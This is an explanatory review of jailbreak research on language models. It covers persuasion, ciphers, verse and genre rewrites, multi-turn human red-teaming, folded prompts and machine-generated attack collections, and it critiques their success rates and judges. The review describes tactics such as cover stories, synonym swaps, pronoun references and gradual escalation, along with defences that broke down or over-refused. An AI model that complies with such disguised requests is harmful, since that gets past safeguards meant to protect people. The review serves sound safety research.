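The judge, a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on the team's human labels, compared each reply, decoded or translated back into English where necessary, with the original request. A reply that answered a milder version of the question should therefore have counted as a refusal. Half of the 7,040 human labels were for replies to reformulated requests, including bulleted lists that looked helpful but did not do what the original request asked. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect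 agreement, compared with 0.53 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.37 for a keyword rule.

Persuasion was by far the most effective, raising GPT-4o's compliance from 30% to between 82% and 95%, depending on the technique. It is unlikely that compliance rose because the rewording changed the aim of the request, since replies still had to fulfil the original request to count as compliance.

Some newer models resist persuasion much better, but progress has been uneven. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a single persuasive message worked 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1, far more often than on Fable 5 and within a percentage point of the success rate of a full automated search. Giving a request a good cause may not make a smaller Claude model more likely to comply. *Door-in-the-Face* tested two versions of 100 requests, one to benefit other people and one to benefit the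 user. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the first and 76.5% of the second, a difference well within chance.

The ciphers usually lowered compliance because the models couldn't read them. Xie and colleagues count nonsensical replies as refusals, so Mistral 7B is recorded as refusing every request in Atbash, although it had complied with two-thirds of the plain requests. GPT-4o could read enough of the Caesar cipher to comply more often than usual.

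How often a model complies also depends on how well it understands the language. Mistral 7B complied less often in Tamil, probably because it understood little of it, whereas Gemma 7B understood enough to answer but had not learned to refuse. GPT-4o behaved much the same in all five languages. The claim that refusals carry over between languages holds fairly well for French, but for Tamil it depends on the model. Among the newer models that Said and Sani tested, GPT-5.1's rate of unsafe replies to present-tense requests rose from 38.3% in English to 70.0% in Hausa, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 60.0% to 51.7%.

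*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports much the same pattern on SORRY-Bench for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. The model complied with 34.7% of requests in Tamil and 29.5% in Malayalam, compared with 15.6% in French. It complied with 0.5% of requests encoded in the Atbash cipher and 4.7% of those in the Caesar cipher. Compliance was higher for slang than for the original requests, and slightly lower for role play. In the study of Claude models, about 50,000 attempts with fixed disguises produced 80 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, and a similar number of attempts produced 17 from Fable 5.

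### Harmful requests in verse

Verse is a more drastic change of style. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested poems on 25 models from nine companies, with one attempt per poem. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, on subjects such as malware, weapons and manipulation. Each poem sets a short scene and ends with an instruction. For a larger test, they had DeepSeek-R1 write verse versions of 1,200 requests from AILuminate, an MLCommons safety test, using five of the handmade poems as style examples.

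Three open models judged the replies by majority vote. The last column below averages the published scores of each company's models.

| Company | Prose requests | Same requests in machine-made verse | 20 handmade poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 87% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 88% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 80% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 75% |
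| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 70% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 30% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% | 62% |

The machine-made verse is the better evidence because it has a prose baseline. Verse has a large effect on most companies' models, but the effect is not "universal". GPT-5 nano's compliance rate rose only from 0.8% in prose to 1.5% in verse, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 2.3% to 0.6%.

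The 62% for the handmade poems is harder to interpret. Bisconti and colleagues report no results for the same 20 requests in prose, so it's unclear how much the verse contributed. They also label the poems the "Top 20" in the heading of their results, which suggests that they chose them from a larger set. They argue that the effect doesn't depend on handcrafted artistry, but on Anthropic's models the handmade poems worked about six times as often as the machine-made ones. Skilled writing may matter more than they allow, though the two sets also ask for different things, which could explain some of the difference.

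It is hard to tell whether the poems kept the intent of the original requests. The team checked that each machine-made poem stayed in the same hazard category and discarded fewer than 1%. A poem could pass this check and still be a vaguer or milder request than the original. The only sample poem in the paper is a harmless stand-in that ends with a request for instructions on baking a layered cake. If the real poems are as allegorical, a model might answer without detecting the hidden request, though its answer should then contain little harmful content.

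The judges' rules also leave some doubt about whether replies labelled unsafe would help anyone cause harm. Instructions for a harmful act count as unsafe, but so does "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request", even if the reply contains nothing usable. One of the two published examples of an unsafe reply promises a protocol for entering a "veiled sanctum", which could belong to a fantasy story. Human reviewers labelled 600 of the roughly 60,000 replies. The paper reports that they agreed strongly with the judges but gives no figure.

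Outsiders can't settle the matter because the team withheld the poems. The same lab also withheld the prompts and the models' replies for *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up that hides requests in stories, but it offers other researchers access case by case. Withholding a text is reasonable when it might help someone build a weapon, but less clearly necessary for milder hazards such as defamation. Publishing some of the poems on those milder hazards, along with the models' replies, would let others check how the replies were judged.

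The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent in places. Bisconti and colleagues argue that verse works better than MLCommons' own jailbreaks, which they say raise the rate of unsafe replies from about 10% to 20%, but their table shows a rise from 20.1% to 39.9%. The comparison is weak with either pair of numbers because MLCommons used a different judge.

### Is it the verse or the vocabulary?

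*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examined what the poems change. The researchers first repeated the test on Qwen3-14B, where the success rate rose from 10.4% in prose to 46.9% in verse. They then took 30 pairs of prose and verse requests, removed features such as rhyme from the poems and added such features to the prose.

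Removing rhyme made the model refuse 5 of the 30 poems it had answered. Adding rhyme to prose made it answer 7 of 30 requests it had refused, but in all seven cases the rhyme had forced the writers to replace an alarming word with a synonym. The team then moved the harmful terms from the prose into the poems, which consistently changed the outcomes. They conclude that no single poetic device is responsible, and that the poems work because they accumulate unusual features and lose words the model has learned to refuse.

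Verse may work partly because poets avoid blunt words. Technical terms, which raised compliance in every model that Xie and colleagues tested, may work in a similar way. If the model understands the synonym well enough to give the harmful answer, the request's aim hasn't changed and the refusal depended on a word. The experiment used only 30 pairs and one mid-sized model, so it can't show how much of the effect in other models comes from vocabulary.

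In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) at the same lab tested newer models with AILuminate requests rewritten as theological debates, bureaucratic documents, cyberpunk tales, fragmented texts and stream-of-consciousness memoirs. Across 31 models, the direct requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Theological debates worked best, at 64.7%, and memoirs worst, at 36.8%.

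| Model | Rewritten requests that got unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, which had resisted nearly all the machine-made poems, did much worse on these prompts. Besides changing the style, however, these prompts give the model a scholarly task, such as resolving the theological debate, and ask it to write out the result as a modern protocol. The added task makes them more like the jailbreak prompts of 2023 than a simple change of tense.

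The judging probably exaggerates the gap between direct and rewritten requests. Under the published instructions, the judges see only the model's reply and must mark anything uncertain as unsafe. This makes little difference to direct requests, because a plain refusal is easy to judge. But when a model interprets a theological debate and produces a vague protocol, the judges have to guess what the protocol is for. If they had seen the original request, as the judge in SORRY-Bench did, they could have checked whether the reply fulfilled it.

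## Conversations written by people: Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks

A person chatting with a model can read a refusal, guess what caused it and try something else, whereas rewording a request as a past-tense question or a poem doesn't depend on the model's replies. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to adapt their requests in this way against models with some of the strongest published defences. The researchers, who worked at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and safety testing to AI developers, compiled Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) from the successful attempts. It contains 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages, or between five and six per conversation on average.

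### How the red teamers worked

A red teamer attacks a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Nearly all the red teamers in this study had already tested at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six of them worked on each defence.

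The red teamers used an ordinary chat window. They could choose between three temperatures, but they couldn't see inside the model or edit its replies. For each forbidden request, one red teamer had 30 minutes and then rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful. After a partial success, a second red teamer started from scratch without seeing what the first had tried. A reviewer checked every full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer got another 30 minutes, and a second reviewer checked the result. A single request could take up to 90 minutes of attack time.

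GPT-4o then made a final check, in which it could reject a success but not add one. It rejected 6% to 12% of the conversations the reviewers had approved, depending on the defence, so the published rates are slightly lower than the reviewers' own.

The red teamers labelled each successful jailbreak with its main tactic, chosen from seven that Scale AI had identified over dozens of commercial projects. The simplest is a direct request. Request framing puts the request in a story, an emergency or a piece of code. Obfuscation hides the harmful part behind substitute words, odd characters or a mass of harmless text. Injection means specifying what the reply must contain, output format means requesting a particular form such as an email, and echoing means asking the model to repeat or expand a harmful statement. "Hidden intention streamline" is a series of questions that seem harmless individually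 but together make up the forbidden request.

Only hidden intention streamline needs several turns by definition. Each of the other six can fit in one message, and people had used several of them that way in jailbreak prompts from 2023. Red teamers who combined tactics also had to pick one label, so the labels don't show how many conversations depended on a gradual approach.

About 92% of the successful conversations in the main test had more than one turn. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the tactics suit longer conversations, but the red teamers had no instructions to keep their conversations short. In two of the published examples, the first message only asks the model to read a text without commenting on it.

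### Four defences, people and programs

The main test used 240 harmful requests from *HarmBench* (2024), which also provides a standard procedure for comparing automated attacks and defences. The requests cover misinformation, cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and other illegal or harmful acts.

All four defences build on Llama 3 8B. RR, also known as circuit breakers, trains the model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content, which often turns the reply into gibberish. CYGNET, a commercial model from Gray Swan AI, works similarly. LAT trains the model to behave safely while researchers disturb its internal activations, and DERTA trains it to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful reply.

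Li and colleagues compared the red teamers with six automated single-turn attacks. In the "any of the six" row, a request counts as broken if at least one automated attack succeeded.

| | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Any of the six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0%* |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0%* |
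| Average time for a human success (minutes) | 13.9 | 17.3 | 12.6 | 16.5 |

*From CYGNET's makers, who ran fewer of these attacks and may have used a different system prompt.

The paper's main claim is that people achieved attack success rates above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates for automated attacks. This describes LAT and CYGNET best. People broke RR on only about half of the requests, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. Still, people succeeded far more often than automated attacks against every defence. The automated results were also a poor guide to the human ones, since CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against people.

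Some of the apparent strength of these defences came from behaviour that also made the models less useful to ordinary users. In an optional survey, one red teamer said a model with RR-style behaviour could break down even when asked what doctors do, because the answer would mention disease. Several found that particular words led to gibberish and that substitutes often avoided it. Sorokoletova and colleagues similarly found that some refusals of harmful verse depended on vocabulary.

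### Knowledge that training was supposed to remove

Machine unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities, so that even a successful jailbreak cannot extract that knowledge. Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method called RMU to Llama 3 8B and tested the resulting model on 43 biosecurity questions, which they had converted from multiple choice to open-ended.

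The red teamers got answers to 11 more questions than all six automated attacks combined (25.6 percentage points) and 17 more than the best single attack (39.6 points). But they succeeded less often than against any of the defences in the main test, even though they had much more time. Most lacked the technical background to make progress within the 30-minute limit, so the researchers removed it and stopped after 240 hours in total, an average of more than five hours per question.

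People with little biology training are unlikely to have supplied the answers themselves, so the model probably still had some of the knowledge. A comparison with a model that had never learned the material would have made this more certain. The result also gives little idea of what a biologist could have recovered.

### Was it the turns?

The people in this study had advantages besides extra turns. They were skilled, could restart a conversation or change the temperature, and could send as many messages as time allowed. Their success rate is therefore an ASR@$k$ with an unknown $k$ that varies between requests. Li and colleagues caution against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison, and they didn't test the same people with a single message.

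The number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, because some programs make far more attempts than people do. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that GCG, a program that searches for adversarial suffixes, typically takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to find one suffix. That is 256,000 queries, many more than a person could type in 90 minutes, yet GCG succeeded on only 2.9% of the requests against RR. The red teamers presumably made better use of each reply.

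PAIR, another of the six, also adapts to the target's replies. An attacking model rewrites its prompt after each failure and can succeed in about twenty queries, according to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026). Its success rate was only 5.4% on RR and 5.8% on LAT. But PAIR sends the target a single new message each time, and its attacking model may have been less skilled than an expert, so its low scores don't isolate the effect of multiple turns either.

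A stronger automated attack later did better than the red teamers on one of these defences. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers. The low automated score for RR in 2024 was therefore partly due to weak attacks. The two tests may have used different versions of the model and different requests, but the later result shows that breaking this defence doesn't require a human conversation.

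Nasr and colleagues also found that people did better than an automated search on a selected set of prompt injection scenarios, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. People collectively succeeded in every scenario, and the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A scenario counted as a success if any one of the more than 500 people in the competition succeeded, so the 100% isn't a typical participant's success rate.

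To isolate the effect of multiple turns, a tester has to send the same content both in one message and in pieces over several turns. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, using coded requests, in which harmless words stood for harmful ones, along with the key to the code. Across eight models, the single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split versions 24.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

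Models differed more than the averages show. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split across several messages and 8.3% only as a single message. Of those that worked on GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none only when split. These figures exaggerate the effect of format because Gibbs and colleagues ran each version once, and two runs of the same version would sometimes have given different results. Their split messages also followed a fixed template, whereas a red teamer can choose the next message after reading the last reply.

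### Replaying the successful conversations

Scale AI provides MHJ for non-commercial research to people who apply for access, as Li and colleagues explain on the company's website. Its 537 conversations leave out at least 148 of the 685 successes implied by the four success rates in the main test. Some of the missing conversations may have had only one turn, but the team also removed many on biological, chemical and computer security to comply with export rules and reduce the risk of misuse. A model could therefore do well on MHJ without being tested on many of the most dangerous requests that the red teamers got answered.

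A replay of MHJ also cannot measure how often human attackers succeed, because the collection leaves out every failed attempt, including all attempts on requests that nobody managed to break. This makes a replay look more effective than human attackers would be with new requests.

Replaying also has the opposite bias, understating a model's vulnerability, because the attack can't adapt to the model's replies. The release contains the user's messages but not the original model's replies. When a researcher sends those messages to a new model, the fourth message, for example, may refer to something the new model never wrote. A live red teamer would have changed that message. Nobody has measured how far the two biases cancel out.

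Song and colleagues replayed MHJ on five newer models with two judges. First-try success rates ranged from 29% to 49% across the models when the judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and from 5% to 70% when it was GPT-4o-mini. Which model had the highest rate also depended on the judge. It was Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Guard and GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4o-mini.

### Folding a conversation into one message

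Li and colleagues suggested condensing their conversations into single messages. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did so with three simple formats in *One-Shot is Enough*, published as *M2S* ("multi-turn to single-turn"). The formats put the user's messages in a bulleted list, a numbered list, or a short Python program that lists them as questions. The model has to answer all the messages in order in a single reply.

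Ha and colleagues compared the folded messages with a replay of the original conversations on four models. GPT-4o scored the replies with the StrongREJECT rubric, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a success. A reply can reach that score with only 2 out of 5 for both specificity and persuasiveness. Ha and colleagues chose this threshold because it best matched the labels two experts had given to MHJ replies.

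| Model | Original conversation, replayed | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python program | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

The paper's abstract reports success rates of 70.6% to 95.9% and gains of up to 17.5 percentage points over the original conversations. These figures come from the last column, where the attacker has three attempts at each request but the original conversation is tried only once. In the replays by Song and colleagues, allowing five tries instead of one raised MHJ's success rate by 10 to 33 points, so the extra attempts could account for much or all of the gains.

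Taken one at a time, the folding formats beat the replay in six of the twelve comparisons and lost in the other six. The average success rate was 78.5% for the folded messages and 76.8% for the replays. On two other collections of conversations, individual formats beat the replay in 16 of 24 comparisons.

In ten of the twelve MHJ comparisons, folding did reduce the number of replies with a perfect score of 1. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the replays got a perfect score, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of the folded messages. A model that has to answer five questions at once may give less detail on each. The scoring may have favored the folded versions, because Ha and colleagues scored only the last reply in a conversation, while the reply to a folded message contains the answers to all the original messages.

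Folding a conversation into a single prompt should weaken some tactics more than others. For example, telling the model to continue after it has refused should work less well, because in a single prompt the model has not yet refused. Ha and colleagues report that this tactic depends heavily on real turns, but only one of its 18 cases fell from a high score to zero, while ten scored high in both forms.

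The results suggest that the red teamers needed the conversation mainly to find wording that worked, and that much of this wording still works when someone else sends it in one message. But the results don't rule out a further benefit from a live conversation, because the comparison was with a replay, which can't adapt to new replies, and the four target models had none of the special defences that Li and colleagues tested. Automated attackers such as Crescendo, which escalates over several turns, make it easier to vary the number of turns and the number of retries separately, as Zhang and colleagues do.

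Folding may also help defenders. Llama Guard classed 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the folded versions, depending on the format. The folded messages got past it more often than the originals only when the attacker could try all three formats and keep the best result. *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes training filters on folded conversations, which also take less compute to process. In MHJ, folding cut the average length from 2,732 tokens to 1,096, partly because it leaves out the model's earlier replies.

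## Multi-turn collections written by models: SafeDialBench and MultiBreak

The red teamers behind MHJ needed about 15 minutes for each successful attack, and their collection contains only 537 conversations. Models can write attack conversations much faster. In one early project, GPT-4 expanded 1,400 requests into dialogues for about $400. The harder part is varying the conversations and making sure the last message still asks for something harmful.

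### Short dialogues and repeated stories

*CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) took 100 harmful prompts from each of 14 categories in the existing BeaverTails set. GPT-4 turned each prompt into a three-turn dialogue whose last question refers back to the alarming part without naming it. For example, after some talk about cinema ushers, the last question might be how people get past "them".

The dialogues raised the share of harmful replies from 14.5% to 39.4% on Llama 2 7B, but lowered it from 34.9% to 11.0% on Llama 3 8B. The paper still reports an ASR of 30.5% for Llama 3, because it bases ASR on drops in GPT-4's harmlessness scores between the single prompt and the dialogue. In a check of 50 dialogues, Yu and colleagues found three in which the final question had changed in meaning or become milder.

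Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Red Queen*, built a much larger collection of 56,000 conversations by inserting each of 1,400 harmful actions into 40 prewritten scenarios. In each conversation, the user claims to have discovered someone else's plan and asks what such a plan would look like, supposedly to stop it. The target model receives the whole conversation and writes only the final reply. GPT-4o complied with 0.6% of the direct requests and 82.1% of the conversations. It still complied with 64.7% when the user's messages were combined into one, so the cover story accounted for most of the increase.

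The 56,000 conversations precisely measure how a model reacts to one cover story told in 40 ways, but they are much less informative about other attacks. The actions also overlap. After removing near-duplicates, Song and colleagues later counted 656 distinct requests in Red Queen and 961 in CoSafe.

### SafeDialBench

Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) aimed for more variety in *SafeDialBench*, which has 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, about half in Chinese and half in English. Human annotators played the user, using seven strategies and adapting each message to the replies of GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM. Because models wrote only the assistant's side, the collection falls between MHJ and the fully machine-written ones.

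| Strategy | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Scene construction | Presents the request as protective or beneficial |
| Purpose reversal | Gets constructive advice, then asks for the opposite |
| Role play | Gives the model a character to keep up |
| Topic change | Moves gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful one |
| Reference attack | Replaces harmful terms with pronouns and neutral descriptions, as in CoSafe |
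| Fallacy attack | Argues from a false premise to a harmful conclusion |
| Probing questions | Asks about increasingly sensitive matters |

At test time, the target model continues the stored dialogues, which include the earlier replies from the other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores each new reply from 1 to 10 on whether it recognises the risk (detection), responds safely (handling) and holds its position under pressure (consistency). A dialogue's score is that of its lowest-scoring turn, and a score below 7 counts as a successful attack.

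This standard is strict because it counts a reply scoring 5 or 6 as a broken refusal, even though the scoring guide calls those scores "satisfactory" and gives them to replies that spot the obvious problem and keep a basically safe position. Judging each dialogue by its lowest-scoring turn also gives a ten-turn dialogue more chances to fail than a three-turn one. The success rates are therefore much higher than the share of dialogues in which a model gave dangerous help.

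Among the 19 models tested, Baichuan2-7B had the highest ASR, at 69.6%, and GPT-4o had the lowest. The average scores for the three abilities were close together, between 6.6 and 8.3 for the 18 models tested in both languages. GPT-4o scored lowest on detection and highest on handling in all six areas of harm. A model can hardly handle a risk it has missed, but it can handle one without discussing it by giving a short refusal. The detection score may therefore partly measure how much a model says about the danger.

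The ranking of models is not dependable. Cao and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions, rescored a sample, and concluded that the rankings held. But in their published figures, GPT-4o now has the highest ASR of the 17 models in that test, averaging about 71% across the six areas. Either the ranking depends heavily on how the instructions are worded or one set of figures contains a mistake.

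The results for the strategies are only partly consistent. Purpose reversal did well throughout, with success rates of 69% to 81% on four models in a separate comparison. Topic change had little effect in the main analysis but ranked second or third of the seven strategies on all four models in the comparison.

### How Song and colleagues built MultiBreak

For MultiBreak, released in May 2026, Song and colleagues automated both the writing and the testing. They first pooled CoSafe, Red Queen, SafeDialBench, MHJ and HarmfulQA with ten sets of single requests. They then looked for near-duplicates using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Removing near-duplicates cut AdvBench, which StrongREJECT had criticised for its repeated bomb requests, from 520 requests to 125.

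They also tested the older conversations on seven commercial models and dropped those that rarely worked. This left 2,201 conversations and a separate pool of 3,010 intents, the harmful requests that conversations are meant to get answered.

Next, they fine-tuned three open models on the conversations to turn them into attack generators. Ordinary models often refused to write attacks or strayed from the intent. Against Mistral 7B, conversations from a model that had only been given instructions succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 25% after fine-tuning. For each intent, a generator writes three conversations, each with a random length of two to six turns. It writes only the user's messages, all in advance.

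Each conversation then goes to four small open models, and Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini judge the replies. Let $V$ be the set of target models, $J$ the set of judges, and $j(c, v(c))$ the verdict of judge $j$ on model $v$'s reply to conversation $c$, which is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The success term is the average verdict,

$$a(c) = \frac{1}{|V||J|}\sum_{v \in V}\sum_{j \in J} j(c, v(c)).$$

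The disagreement term $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of the same verdicts. The faithfulness term $f(q,c)$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the intent $q$ and the conversation, which is close to 1 when they are about the same thing. The rule is

$$\begin{cases}\text{accept} & \text{if } a \ge 0.75 \text{ and } f \ge 0.5,\\ \text{rewrite} & \text{if } a < 0.75,\ \sigma \ge 0.2 \text{ and } f \ge 0.5,\\ \text{discard} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

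Four models and two judges give eight verdicts, so a conversation needs at least six successes to be accepted. The disagreement term has less effect than it appears to, because for verdicts of 0 and 1, $\sigma = \sqrt{a(1-a)}$, and a single success in eight already gives 0.33. So a faithful conversation with one to five successes is rewritten, and one with none is discarded.

The faithfulness check is the weakest because similar embeddings show only that a conversation has stayed on topic. A question about how banks detect money laundering is close in topic to a request for help laundering money. As the paper defines them, the judges are given the conversation and the reply but not the original intent, so they may not detect that a request has become milder.

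Another model, Qwen2.5 7B, rewrites a conversation into five to ten versions, with instructions to keep the intent and ask for more concrete detail. The published procedure requires only that a rewritten version reach the success threshold, and does not recheck its faithfulness.

MultiBreak adds accepted conversations to the training data and retrains the generators. It also removes intents that already have a successful conversation, so later rounds concentrate on the rest. The final collection has 10,389 conversations covering 2,665 intents, about four per intent.

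The conversations vary more in topic than in tactics. By the team's own classification, about 91% rely on gradual escalation or on a role or scene. Only 27 conversations rely on logical tricks, a group that includes the purpose reversal and fallacy attacks that worked well in SafeDialBench.

### Success rates on five models

Song and colleagues tested the collection on five models and compared it with CoSafe, MHJ, Red Queen and the English half of SafeDialBench. The last column gives the highest first-attempt rate among those four.

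| Target model | Judge | MultiBreak ASR@1 | MultiBreak ASR@10 | Best older collection, ASR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Llama Guard | 83.3% | 96.8% | 29.3% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 26.6% | 77.9% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama Guard | 81.1% | 95.4% | 43.7% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 86.1% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard | 68.2% | 93.8% | 48.8% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 63.0% | 95.7% | 51.2% |
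| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Llama Guard | 67.7% | 89.0% | 40.1% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 69.6% | 88.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Llama Guard | 74.8% | 88.4% | 40.2% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 80.4% | 93.2% | 70.1% |

MultiBreak leads in every row on the first attempt, but the size of the lead depends on the judge. The abstract's largest gain, 54 percentage points, comes from Llama Guard's verdicts on the DeepSeek model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gain on the same model is three points.

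Human labels support the higher success rates. The published agreement figures are consistent with a sample of 149 replies per target model, of which people labeled 70% to 94% harmful. But Song and colleagues report no human labels for the older collections, so these labels don't confirm the lead over them. The figures also imply that the GPT judge flagged only 3% to 19% of the sampled replies from the three open models, compared with 27% to 63% in the main test. The judge may have changed, since the table of human labels lists GPT-4.1-mini instead of GPT-4o-mini.

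### How much of the success is selection?

MultiBreak includes only conversations that succeeded in at least six of eight verdicts, so a high success rate on similar models is partly built into the collection. Suppose a generator's conversations work one time in five, and a researcher keeps only those that worked. If the target models reply in much the same way again, the kept conversations will succeed nearly every time, even though the generator's own success rate is still one in five.

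The best measure of this effect comes from a small side experiment in which Song and colleagues gave their fine-tuned generators 50 new intents and tested the output, apparently without filtering it. Conversations of two to six turns succeeded 14.8% to 20.8% of the time on the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models in the table. The finished collection had succeeded 26.6% to 83.3% of the time on the same models. The new intents may have been harder, and the paper doesn't name the judge for this test. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the collection's success comes from filtering.

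Two of the judges in the table had also chosen the conversations. With two newer judges that had no part in the selection, an older collection beat MultiBreak in four of ten comparisons, including both of those on Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of the advantage carries over to new models. In a further experiment, the team used GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to select 880 new conversations and then tried them on GPT-5. With Llama Guard as the judge, the success rate was 32.4%, compared with 8.7% for the best older collection, but with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rates were 54.9% and 51.9%. The judges' results differed even more for CoSafe, which had a success rate on GPT-5 of 0.6% according to Llama Guard and 51.9% according to GPT-4o-mini.

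Selection also makes it misleading to compare MultiBreak with programs that write their messages during the conversation. Song and colleagues ran two such programs, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, with one attempt per intent. On GPT-4.1-mini, X-Teaming succeeded 49.9% of the time, ActorAttack 38.0%, and MultiBreak 71.0%. But the two programs had to write new attacks, while MultiBreak's conversations had already worked elsewhere.

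The filter also changed the mix of topics in the collection. Advice on regulated matters such as medicine, law and finance made up 8.2% of the original intents but 24.8% of the finished conversations. The share on fraud and market deception fell from 20.2% to 8.7%, and 345 intents dropped out entirely. Song and colleagues attribute the shift to some categories being harder to jailbreak than others. A filter that keeps whatever models answer will favour subjects they refuse less often, which was also the problem with the policy-based questions about wills and savings.

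The collection is still useful, because comparing two models requires conversations that at least some models answer. MHJ also contains only successful attacks. But if one collection has a higher ASR than another, it may have a stricter filter rather than better attacks.

### The comparison with single messages

Song and colleagues also report that the advantage of conversations over single messages grows with the number of turns. In the five categories where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations did up to 44.8 percentage points better.

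The gap in this comparison could come from the extra turns, a better generator or the filtering. A different program, ADV-LLM, wrote the single messages, and the paper doesn't mention putting them through MultiBreak's acceptance rule. Choosing the five categories with the lowest single-message scores also exaggerates the gain, since some of those scores will have been low by chance.

In the experiment with 50 new intents, which is less affected by selection, longer conversations did not consistently succeed more often. Going from 2–6 turns to 7–10 turns raised the success rate by one point on the DeepSeek model and two on the Qwen model, but lowered it by six on Llama. Combining each conversation into one message, as Ha and colleagues did with MHJ, would be a cleaner test.

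### When the next message no longer fits

Like a replay of MHJ, a MultiBreak script does not change in response to the target model's replies. Suppose the second message is "Which cinema doors do staff watch least?" and the third is "Thanks, now put those doors in order." If the model declines to name any doors, it still receives the third message, with thanks for information it never gave. In several published examples, the last message is a thank-you or a request to summarise earlier steps.

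A model's style of refusal can therefore affect its score. Song and colleagues observe that Llama 3.1 tends to refuse in a few words and stop, whereas GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 often give a warning and then a related answer. A related answer gives a script more to build on. This may partly explain Llama 3.1's lower score under Llama Guard, and a live attacker might do better against Llama 3.1 than the script does.

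The team had GPT-4.1-mini rate how naturally the conversations flowed on a scale from 0 to 1, and the results fit this explanation. MultiBreak averaged 0.947 with GPT-4.1-mini as the target but 0.706 with Llama, where it scored below both Red Queen and ActorAttack. Song and colleagues point out that live conversations are hard to produce in large numbers.

SafeDialBench avoids mismatched messages by storing the earlier replies too. But as with a chain-of-utterance prompt, a model that would have refused at the second turn then has to continue from concessions it didn't make. A model may also benefit from warnings in the stored replies that it would not have given itself.

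### Training on attack conversations

Developers can also use these conversations as training data. Jiang and colleagues paired 11,200 successful Red Queen conversations with safe replies and trained three Llama 3.1 models to prefer the safe ones. The attack's success rate fell from 19.8% to 1.2% on the 8B model and from 50.2% to 0.1% on the 405B model, with little change in reasoning or instruction following. The new test conversations came from the same attack collection, so the models may mainly have learned to recognise its cover story. The reported tests also don't measure over-refusal, and the trained models could refuse to help someone who really has discovered a friend's plan.

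*MUSE* (2025) includes tests on other attack methods. In that paper, training models on generated multi-turn attacks lowered the attack success rate by up to 24% compared with a standard form of preference training.

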